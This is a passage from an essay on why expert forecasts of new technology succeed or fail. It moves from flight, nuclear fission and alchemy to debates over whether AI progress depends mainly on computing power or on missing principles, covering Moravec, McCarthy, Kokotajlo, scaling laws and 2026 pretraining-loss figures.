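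Another famous forecast was partly a joke, though people now quote its figure as if someone had calculated it. On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's full-sized aircraft first fell into the Potomac, the *New York Times* ran an editorial titled *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer supposed that evolution might need a thousand years to turn a bird with rudimentary wings into a good flier, and ten thousand for a bird with no wings, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might build a working flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later.

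Wilbur Wright's pessimism is more instructive, because he knew more about the problem than almost anyone. In a 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he said he had told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. That same year he told the engineers in Chicago that only balance and steering remained. He had correctly identified the largest missing piece, but his estimate of the time remaining was still about 25 times too long. AI researchers make the same kind of forecast in surveys.

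Wilbur Wright also misjudged his rivals. In January 1908, in the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he repeated a prediction that anyone working independently would need at least five years to solve the problem. He recalled that two years earlier, three aviation enthusiasts in France had predicted that someone there would surpass the Wrights within three months. They had been much too hopeful, but Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circle near Paris the same month as Wright's letter. Whether Farman's success was independent is arguable, since the French knew something of the Wrights' work.

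### A fact that really was missing

At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that splitting a single atom might release much more energy than the proton that split it had carried, but that on average experimenters could not expect to gain energy this way. He said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Moonshine in Rutherford's brain* (2011) reproduces the report in *The Times*.

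Rutherford was discussing the proton beam that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently built at his laboratory in Cambridge. When a proton split a lithium nucleus, the reaction released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles), while the proton needed only a few hundred thousand. But at 250,000 electronvolts only about one proton in a billion caused a reaction, so the beam took in more than ten million times as much energy as the reactions released. Europhysics News (2011) also says Rutherford was right about single reactions.

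Rutherford went further on another occasion, saying of commercially useful atomic energy that "we are not likely ever to be able to" control it, according to a biography quoted in an editors' note in Szilard (1968), *Reminiscences*. His prediction covered every method, including those nobody had thought of, and he had no calculation to support it.

Rutherford may also not have believed what he said. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and played the idea down because he feared a terrible weapon. That is hard to prove, but if Jenkin is right, Rutherford's public statement is poor evidence of what the best-informed expert thought.

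Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his account, he thought of a way round Rutherford's objection while crossing Southampton Row. The BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* points out that he told the story twice with slightly different details.

Szilard's idea was to use neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. A nucleus repels a proton because both are positively charged, but a neutron has no charge and can enter easily. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, they could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. Eighty doublings would be enough to split every atom in about a kilogram of uranium, and the reaction would continue without a beam.

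There would also have to be enough material, because neutrons escape through its surface. Neutrons are produced throughout the volume, which grows as the cube of the size, while the surface grows as the square. The rule that Newcomb used to argue against large flying machines therefore favours large reactors. Szilard included this idea, now called critical mass, in a British patent application in the spring of 1934, and later kept the patent secret by assigning it to the Admiralty.

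He still had to find the right element. He suspected beryllium, because its published mass implied that it could break into two lighter nuclei and a neutron. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. Like the Wrights in 1900, he had relied on a bad number from the literature. He thought of testing all 92 elements but could not interest any physicist in the work. Patrick Blackett told him he would have "no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". One passage of the 1934 application named uranium and thorium as elements that had energy to release, but nobody yet knew of a chain reaction that would release it.

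Physicists were closer to the evidence than they realised. In Rome that same year, Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought he had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but neither she nor Fermi tested this. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium, after a similar experiment. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split, and they named the process fission.

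Fermi was still doubtful early in 1939. By Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when another physicist asked what that meant, he said ten percent. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's summary of their difference: Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. They could agree on the physics and still disagree about this, because Szilard was asking what would follow if Fermi's ten percent chance came true.

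By March 1939, groups in New York and Paris had found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. From then on the principle was known and the gap was one of engineering. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* says Szilard and Fermi expected to need perhaps 5 tons of uranium and 50 tons of graphite to slow the neutrons. The reactor that Fermi's team ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942 used nearly 400 tons of graphite and more than 40 tons of uranium and its oxide.

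About nine years passed between Szilard's idea and a working machine. For the first five, nobody knew the fact the idea depended on, and the engineering took the other four. In early 1939, Szilard himself wrongly thought that nuclear power would be too expensive.

### Treating a missing principle as an engineering problem

Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they expect more effort to solve a problem that requires an undiscovered principle. For well over a thousand years, alchemists tried to turn lead and other cheap metals into gold. Many believed that all metals contained the same few ingredients in different proportions. If they had been right, making gold would have been an engineering problem that a skilled worker could solve by adjusting the mixture with the right furnace and reagents.

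They even seemed to have partial success. Iron left in water containing copper vitriol becomes coated in copper, and some took this as proof that iron could turn into copper. In fact, the iron dissolves and copper already in the water takes its place.

An atom is gold if its nucleus has 79 protons. Chemical reactions rearrange an atom's outer electrons and involve a few electronvolts per atom, while changing a nucleus usually involves millions. Hotter furnaces and purer acids brought the alchemists no nearer to making gold, because their methods affected the electrons and left the nucleus unchanged.

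The principle alchemists needed to make gold came from an unrelated discovery. Henri Becquerel found radioactivity in 1896 while studying minerals that glow, and *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* (Kragh, 2012) dates Rutherford's theory that radioactive atoms disintegrate to 1902. Rutherford reported in 1919 that he had broken up nitrogen nuclei by bombarding them, and in 1941 physicists at Harvard made tiny amounts of radioactive gold from mercury. The alchemists' goal was therefore possible, but centuries of improvement in their equipment would not have helped a forecaster predict when someone would achieve it.

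Newcomb's 1901 article includes a more recent case, a Congress-funded expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Newcomb agreed with the scientists who called the attempt absurd, though people had ridiculed them for it. He asked why nobody proposed to raise the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite whenever a large ship had to leave. Rain over dry land requires moist air from somewhere else, and explosions don't bring it, so a larger budget would not have helped.

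### Which verdicts people remember

Newcomb was right about rainmaking, but hardly anyone quotes him on it. *Side-lights* contains another correct judgment, that nobody could make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known material was strong enough for its weight to withstand the outside pressure. His mistake about flight became famous, and *Scientific American* was already quoting it against him in 1911, in *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*.

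This is selection bias: the cases people hear about differ systematically from the cases that occurred. If a fraction $w$ of all "impossible" verdicts are wrong, and people remember wrong ones with probability $q_w$ and right ones with probability $q_r$, then the share of remembered verdicts that are wrong is

$$\frac{w\,q_w}{w\,q_w+(1-w)\,q_r}$$

Suppose experts give 1,000 such verdicts and 50 are wrong. If people remember one in five of the wrong ones and one in a thousand of the right ones, they remember about ten wrong verdicts and one right one. Someone who knew only the remembered cases would think experts are wrong about 91 percent of the time, when the true figure is 5 percent. No one has counted the real numbers, so we can't get a base rate from a list of famous blunders.

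Retelling distorts the record further. Today in Science History found no original source for two popular quotations in which Newcomb supposedly called flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible" and said that astronomy was nearly complete. Retelling also favors lucky guesses. Szilard was struck that H. G. Wells, in a novel written in 1913, had dated the discovery of artificial radioactivity to 1933, which was almost exactly right, but few readers remember the novels whose dates were wrong.

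Newcomb objected to the argument "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He noted that inventors had seldom solved the problems people had dreamed of for centuries, and had instead produced things nobody had asked for, such as the telegraph and the railway. This was a reasonable base rate, but he applied it to flight without considering that the light engines and careful glider trials of the 1890s had made earlier failures a poor guide.

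### Signs available in advance

Newcomb could have learned that he was wrong from some of the evidence available in 1901. He predicted that the first flying machine would carry no more than an insect, yet Langley, who worked in Washington, where Newcomb lived, had flown a 30-pound steam model more than half a mile in 1896. Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides. An argument that rules out something people have already done must contain a mistake, and a reader can know this without finding the mistake.

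Newcomb later drew the wrong lesson from Maxim, too. He took the fact that Maxim had not followed up his experiment as evidence of an insurmountable difficulty. But an inventor may stop because the work costs too much, which is little evidence of whether someone else could succeed.

Readers can also tell how much an expert's verdict covers when it is given. Rutherford based his remark about proton beams on measurements of how seldom the beam caused a reaction, but his remark about "ever" had to cover methods he had not examined. Newcomb's law likewise applied to machines of one shape, but he also made a claim about every possible combination. In each case the narrow statement was right and the broad one wrong, and a reader at the time could have noticed that the calculation supported only the narrow one.

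Asking what job the missing piece must do gives a mixed answer for nuclear power. In 1933 Szilard knew exactly what he needed, which was an element that released more neutrons than it absorbed. No alchemist could describe the missing piece for making gold that exactly. But Szilard had no partly working device, and he couldn't tell whether such an element existed. A careful physicist in 1934 could have said that no known law forbade a chain reaction and that testing the 92 elements was the way to find out whether one was possible, but would have had no basis for predicting a date.

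## The case that AI lacked mainly computing power

Unlike Szilard in 1934, AI researchers of the 1970s had machines that partly worked. Their programs played passable chess, did algebra and found edges in photographs. Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, thought the main problem was that computers were far too slow. John McCarthy, who ran the laboratory where Moravec worked and had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote him a page of objections within three weeks.

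### Moravec's estimate

Moravec compared AI with flight. He wrote that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight, as Langley's steam aircraft had shown, but that with enough power "a shingle will fly". He thought aerodynamics was easiest to refine after some experience with poor aeroplanes, and that AI researchers were in effect trying to design perfect ones from first principles. He claimed that they knew brute-force methods for most AI problems but had no computers able to run them, so they spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist.

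More computing power would let researchers try rival methods and see which worked. Programs could also take over some of the work, such as doing algebra or producing efficient code, and each gain would speed up the next.

Moravec estimated how much power AI needed from the human visual system:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points.
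2. In the retina, a thin layer of nerve cells performs one simple operation on the whole picture, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surroundings from each point. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as such a layer, which suggests a thousand operations per picture.
3. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, so the system performs 10,000 of these million-point operations every second.
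4. The PDP-10, a computer widely used in AI research, needed at least 10 seconds for one operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million points would take it 160 seconds.

Matching human vision would therefore take 1.6 million PDP-10s (10,000 × 160). Moravec cut this to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. Programming in Lisp, which was convenient to write but slow to run, would have multiplied the number of machines by 10 to 100, while purpose-built circuits would have greatly reduced it. The weakest step is the second, where he assumed that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina.

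He concluded that engineers could close the gap in a decade, and sketched a way of connecting many processors to do it.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, saw "no guarantee" that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, or just human-level vision, even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. McCarthy also believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough.

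Yet he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in computing power. The two opinions are compatible, because faster computers can make the missing ideas easier to find even though the ideas are still needed.

He also thought it was a fallacy to favour neural networks because animals have them, since evolution can't reach every design that an engineer can, though he said he might have misunderstood Moravec on this. He dismissed a speculation about battles of wits between sperm whales and squid as "far out". He shared the general optimism, but he called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

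McCarthy supported that last objection with Moravec's own figures. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, for one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the KL-10, a newer model, the job would take 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. A slow computer only delays a program that works, so if Moravec really knew how to see by brute force, he could have shown it on a single photograph.

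### How the forecast turned out

Moravec assumed that a PDP-10 executed about a million instructions a second, so 100,000 of them would execute 100 billion. In 1985 the Cray-2, one of the fastest computers then available, peaked at about 2 billion operations a second. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel became the first machine to pass 100 billion on the standard test in 1993. Graphics cards that cost a few hundred dollars reached that speed in about 2005. The forecast was therefore about seven years early for national laboratories and nearly twenty for everyone else.

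Computers didn't begin to see when they became fast enough, either. The breakthrough in recognising photographs came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on two graphics cards. Each card was rated at about 1.6 trillion operations a second, equivalent to 1.6 million PDP-10s, which was Moravec's figure before he reduced it. His 1976 estimate was remarkably good for its time, though the match is partly luck, since his instructions and a graphics card's operations are different things and the network only named what was in a picture.

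McCarthy's test left out the computation needed for learning, and so did Moravec. The same network learned its operations from 1.2 million labelled photographs rather than having them chosen by hand. At 160,000 seconds a picture, a PDP-10 would have needed about 6,000 years to go through those photographs once, and the team went through them about 90 times. McCarthy was right that a slow computer could demonstrate a known method, but it could not demonstrate one that first had to be learned.

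For training a network, however, an idea mattered more than any computer. Training has to work out how each connection affects the network's error. Backpropagation does this by working backwards through the network once, which takes as much computation as a few runs of the network. The alternative is to change one connection at a time and run the network again after each change. GPT-3 had 175 billion connection strengths, so adjusting all of them once this way would take 175 billion runs.

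This reduces the computation by a factor of tens of billions, more than the billion-fold increase that McCarthy thought might not be enough. Substitutes that need less computation, by changing many connections at random, would narrow the difference, but they learn much more slowly in large networks. Paul Werbos described how to use backpropagation for neural networks in a 1974 thesis that few people read. The method became widely known in 1986, the year Moravec's decade ended.

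Computing power was necessary too. Moravec described the PDP-10 as having 2<sup>18</sup> memory locations, or about 262,000. Storing GPT-3's connection strengths alone, one per location, would fill the memory of about 670,000 PDP-10s. Nobody has yet shown how to produce language like GPT-3's on a PDP-10, though McCarthy could have argued that GPT-3 is a wasteful way to produce it.

### Shorty and Longs

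In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo updated Moravec's argument and focused it on neural networks. He wrote it partly as a dialogue between Shorty, who expects advanced AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't. They have the conversation twice in almost the same words, once about AI and once about flying machines in the late 1800s.

Longs points out that brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, and that artificial networks leave out much of the chemistry of real nerve cells. The Longs of the 1800s points out that birds flap their wings, while the planned flying machines have fixed wings and propellers. Shorty answers both times that the key variables are known and improving fast. These are network size and training time for AI, and engine power and weight for flight.

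Longs replies that nobody knows what the key variables are. People learn from far less data than artificial networks do, and birds soar and steer in ways nobody understands. Evolution needed billions of generations to produce either ability, so engineers may have to search just as long.

Kokotajlo had guessed that flight came soon after engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. He found that the Wrights' engine was close to it, then asked a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for engines from the whole period. The resulting graph showed engines improving steadily, with the first flight at about the point where they matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

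The graph has some weaknesses, most of which Kokotajlo lists himself. Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines. Many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes those engines look worse than they were. The line for birds comes from one species, though Kokotajlo thinks that doubling or halving its value would leave the picture much the same.

A bigger difficulty is that flight never required matching bird muscle, since good wings and propellers let the Wrights fly with a mediocre engine. Predicting only the decade is also a coarse standard. Maxim's run came about nine years before the Wrights' first flight, so the claim survives by that standard, but many people who disagree about AI timelines differ by less than nine years.

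### Power as a substitute for insight

Kokotajlo claims that with more power, more designs work, so a working one is easier to find. He doesn't claim that a bad design starts working if you enlarge it. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would still have failed with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, a small propeller for steering and a low centre of gravity meant to keep it upright. He later admitted it wouldn't stay upright. When such a craft tilts, its thrust tilts with it and still acts along the same line through the craft, so a low centre of gravity does nothing to right it. Rocket engineers call this mistake the pendulum fallacy.

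The error matters because the example was meant to show that enough power makes insight about control unnecessary. A craft like Kokotajlo's has plenty of power, but someone would still have to solve its control problem, as with Maxim's. He conceded that the example worked against his point, though he still thinks the point is sound. He may be right about AI, because larger neural networks trained by the same method have often gained abilities that nobody designed into them, but flight adds little to that evidence.

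### A test for objections

In the essay, Kokotajlo mainly objects to a common form of argument, that AI must be far off because the brain has some property that took evolution ages to produce and that nobody knows how to give to a machine. He replies that brains would be complicated even if AI were easy.

He gives several reasons. A brain ten times the size would use ten times the energy and hardly fit through the birth canal, so evolution favoured a small brain with clever shortcuts. A longer childhood would supply more experience but also more chances of being eaten, so evolution favoured built-in instincts. Selection was already acting on millions of individuals, so elaborate refinements could evolve with little extra testing. And some of the brain's complexity may exist to make animals want to survive and breed, which has little to do with intelligence.

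By Bayes' rule, finding that the brain is complicated hardly changes the odds that AI is hard, because a complicated brain is about as likely if AI is easy as if it is hard. This reasoning is good, but it also implies that the brain isn't evidence that a simple design will be enough.

Kokotajlo says that an objection that AI lacks some property must show that the AI in question needs the property, and that engineers are unlikely to find it soon after they have enough size and training time. He applies this test to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. The fact that people need less data than machines isn't enough to pass it, since aeroplanes can fly even though they use more energy than birds.

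In a better version of the argument, an AI running a company or leading an army would need to learn quickly, because a slow learner's knowledge would go out of date and its mistakes would be serious. The other premises are that researchers have worked on the problem for decades and that the improvement from larger networks isn't steep enough to solve it. Kokotajlo thought this would be a good argument if its premises were true, but he had made them up as plausible examples and suspected that some were false. Someone in 1895, he wrote, could have made equally plausible arguments about the energy efficiency of aeroplanes and about controlling them. Aeroplanes turned out to need less efficiency, and to be easier to control, than those arguments required.

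Control was necessary, though, and the lack of it delayed flight for years after Maxim had enough power. The second half of the test therefore depends heavily on what "soon" means. Such a delay matters to a company deciding how much to invest next year, but a forecaster working in decades can ignore it.

Kokotajlo wanted a study of other inventions with an obvious counterpart in nature to see whether flight was typical. Fusion suggests that it might not be. Someone making Shorty's argument in the 1950s could have correctly named temperature, pressure and time as the key variables, yet there is still no fusion power station.

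His milestone for AI is also hard to date, because he deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, the brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, so thirty years of thought (about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds) takes between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. By the lowest estimate, AI passed the compute part of the milestone in 2020, and by the highest it is still far short.

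### Growth in compute and in efficiency

Krizhevsky's 2012 network trained for five or six days on its two cards, which could have performed at most about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in that time. Training GPT-3 eight years later took at least 200,000 times as many. Most of the increase came from running thousands of chips together for weeks, which is closer to Moravec's plan for connected processors than to building a single faster computer.

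Researchers also learned to predict the gains from added compute. In 2020 a team that included the physicist Jared Kaplan measured how a language model's error falls with its size, data and training compute, and fitted scaling laws to the results. Two years later a team at the AI company DeepMind found that developers had been making their networks too big for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed a network four times its size that had used about the same training compute but less than a quarter of the text. As with the Wrights' lift tables, better measurements improved the result without more power.

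Efficiency has grown in many such steps. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023, or about 177,000-fold over the eleven years. MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but it measures how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones, which is easier than reaching a new level first. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds very fast progress but cautions that changing some statistical assumptions can shift an estimate nearly tenfold.

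The contributions of compute and ideas to these figures are hard to separate because the two depend on each other. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little or even harm in small training runs and help more as the runs grow. In his hypothetical example, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text saves a tenth of the computation at 10<sup>20</sup> operations but is four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. Someone with a small computer would test that design and reasonably discard it. This supports Moravec's claim that a shortage of computing power was distorting AI research.

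The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a similar case. Earlier language networks had to process text one word at a time. A transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones and can process all the words at once during training, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. It was a new idea about how to use compute, and it would have been of little use on a PDP-10.

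### Reasoning

Reinforcement learning is the clearest recent case of an idea adding ability. A model tries tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers now pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, often by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, the error on the text-prediction task, doesn't depend on this second stage. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

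| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three, but its score is third of the four. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, predict text almost equally well but score 130, 133 and 140.

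So at least one large gain didn't come from better pretraining. Reinforcement learning at this scale still uses a lot of compute, though, and the gain also relied on earlier scaling. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-4 could already make productive use of written-out reasoning, and that this prompted the company to train for it. That fits the second half of Kokotajlo's test rather well, because a missing ability became much easier to obtain once the networks were large enough.

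### Pretraining in 2026

Pachocki published the post in November 2026 to argue that companies should track one number, the log-perplexity of a model after pretraining. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability for each possible next one. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

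A lower $L$ means better prediction. OpenAI measured it on part of its own code that the models had not seen in training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, $e^{-L}$ converts them to probabilities. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model that solved open problems. This small improvement in prediction came with a very large gain in ability, and Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. An engine designer in 1900, by contrast, could calculate how much a pound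 of thrust would lift.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit.

A fixed scaling law predicts a slowdown instead. If the loss follows $L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$ and training compute $C$ grows by a factor $g$ every year, then

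$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\alpha\,\ln g\,\left(L-L_\infty\right)$$

As the loss approaches its floor, the last factor shrinks and progress slows. For progress to be seven times as fast at the same loss, $\ln g$ must be seven times as large, so yearly growth must rise from $g$ to $g^7$. If pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow about 16,000-fold a year, which nobody could afford. If it had been growing by 50% a year, it would have to grow 17-fold a year, which is possible for a short time.

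The second case may be closer to the truth. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from the later stage of training, so part of the 2026 speed-up could be a return to pretraining after a pause. OpenAI credits the speed-up mostly to long-term research and compute investments, without saying how much each contributed.

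Some of it could also be a flaw in the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI has only a small amount of test data. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide some progress in 2024, but it can't explain a break two years later.

Anthropic's figures suggest that larger training runs alone don't explain AI's progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. That is at most about 320 times the total for GPT-3, six years earlier. At Ho and colleagues' threefold yearly rate, better methods would have added another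 factor of about 700 in that time.

It is less clear whether progress in ability has sped up as much as progress in reducing loss. METR found no matching break in two broad indices of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR researchers suggested an explanation for the gap, that models differ in how well they use a long output. They presented this as a hypothesis, with less review than their usual reports.

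The cause of Anthropic's speed-up is also disputed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation that found abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of this to AI doing AI research, the feedback Moravec predicted in 1976.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's progress may have sped up simply because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's progress may settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, whereas METR's explanation gives a reason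 to expect further acceleration.

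## The case that AI still lacks a principle

An aeroplane with a better engine climbs faster, but it can't leave the atmosphere because its wings need air. Similarly, people who think AI lacks a principle can accept that progress sped up in 2026 and still doubt that this progress leads to human-level intelligence.

### Brooks's Moon

In his December 2020 essay comparing human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, Brooks expects present AI to change economies and daily life as much as aviation did. But he thinks a hundred years of improving its basic design won't produce human-level intelligence. He says the timelines he gives in expert surveys are ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic ones. He also admits that he held his view before looking for an analogy to fit it, so the analogy explains the view but isn't evidence for it.

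His most interesting point is about gravity. Among planets of equal density, the wider the planet, the stronger the gravity at its surface. Brooks says that today's chemical rockets probably couldn't reach orbit from a planet twice as wide as Earth, and that from one four times as wide, perhaps no chemical rocket could. The rocket equation shows why:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}=e^{\Delta v/v_e}$$

Here $m_0$ is the mass at launch, $m_1$ is the mass that reaches orbit, $\Delta v$ is the speed the rocket has to gain, and $v_e$ is its exhaust speed. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. Reaching low Earth orbit takes a $\Delta v$ of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to air resistance and gravity. The results below assume that this whole requirement grows with the planet's diameter, as orbital speed does.

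| Planet's diameter | Speed needed (km/s) | Launch mass per tonne in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's | 9.4 | 8.5 tonnes |
| Twice Earth's | 18.8 | 72 tonnes |
| Four times Earth's | 37.6 | 5,100 tonnes |

Launching from a planet four times as wide takes a rocket about 600 times as heavy. Rocket engineers can measure their planet, but Brooks argues that AI researchers don't know what human-level intelligence requires, so they can't say even roughly how hard it will be to build. This is a good argument against confident dates, including his own, because someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is can't know that it's very hard.

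Reaching the Moon was also a more ordinary goal than the analogy suggests. Gunpowder rockets are centuries older than aeroplanes, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903, the year the Wrights flew. From then on, reaching the Moon was an engineering gap, and people closed it in 66 years. Brooks thinks AI is in a worse position, because nobody has yet invented its equivalent of the rocket.

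A reader commenting on his essay objected that there is only empty space between an aeroplane's ceiling and the Moon, while there are many useful stages between present AI and human-level AI. If the mind is a machine, people should be able to build parts of it. The reader preferred a comparison with organic chemistry, where chemists gradually made molecules once thought to need a vital force, but conceded that useful stages can mislead by encouraging people to keep building longer ladders. Organic chemistry suggests gradual but not fast progress: Friedrich Wöhler made urea in 1828, and biologists first ran a living cell on a laboratory-made genome in 2010.

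Airships show how a useful stage of a technology can mislead. Dileep George compared current AI to them in a post titled *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI*. A member of a neuroscience forum summed up the approach he was describing as scaling up and adding power without caring much how natural flight works. Airships improve with size because lift grows with volume while drag grows more slowly, so their designers had a regular, measurable reason to build bigger ones. But the *Hindenburg*, about 245 metres long, flew at about 80 miles per hour, and the airliners of its day were more than twice as fast. Regular gains from size, such as those described by AI's scaling laws, therefore don't show that a machine uses the best principle, or one that will reach a particular goal.

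### Control, or a single great idea

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall thought that AI still lacked a counterpart to the Wrights' control. In the Foresight Institute's *Analogical Quadrature*, written around 2010, he expected cheap computing to supply the power and existing narrow programs to supply the lift. In his account, the Wrights beat Langley because they knew an extra "Good Trick". His formula for the power an aeroplane needs mistakenly multiplies by the ratio of lift to drag instead of dividing by it, which would mean that better wings need bigger engines.

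Hall's candidate for control was analogy, the ability to find D when A is to B as C is to D. A machine that could do this could adapt a remembered action to a new situation. If each concept were a point in a suitable space, the answer would be $D=C+B-A$. Hall thought that finding such a space would take search and a few key insights. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov's team at Google trained simple networks on a large amount of text and found that the networks had arranged words in roughly this way. Starting at "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" led to a point near "queen", though nobody had programmed the analogy in. Part of Hall's missing piece had appeared as a by-product of training, but general AI didn't follow, so either analogy was the wrong piece or other pieces were missing too.

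The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argued in "Creative Blocks" (2012; shorter version published by the Oxford Martin School, 2012) that the missing piece is philosophical. Unlike Penrose, he holds that AGI must be possible, because the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain. Yet he claimed that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades.

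Deutsch blames a mistaken theory of knowledge. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing at explanations and discarding those that don't survive criticism, not by extracting them from experience. Deutsch thinks that trying to build a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas is as hopeless as treating infections by balancing the bodily humours.

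He nevertheless thinks that a single idea might be enough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". He reasons that people can create explanations and apes can't, so the instructions for doing so must lie in the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. About 35 million single letters differ, which a file of a few tens of megabytes could record.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* pointed out a weakness in Deutsch's argument. If intelligence needs four things and chimpanzees have three of them, the DNA difference between chimpanzees and humans contains only the fourth, which would be useless without the others. The argument therefore limits what evolution had to add to an ape, but engineers may also have to build what the ape already had.

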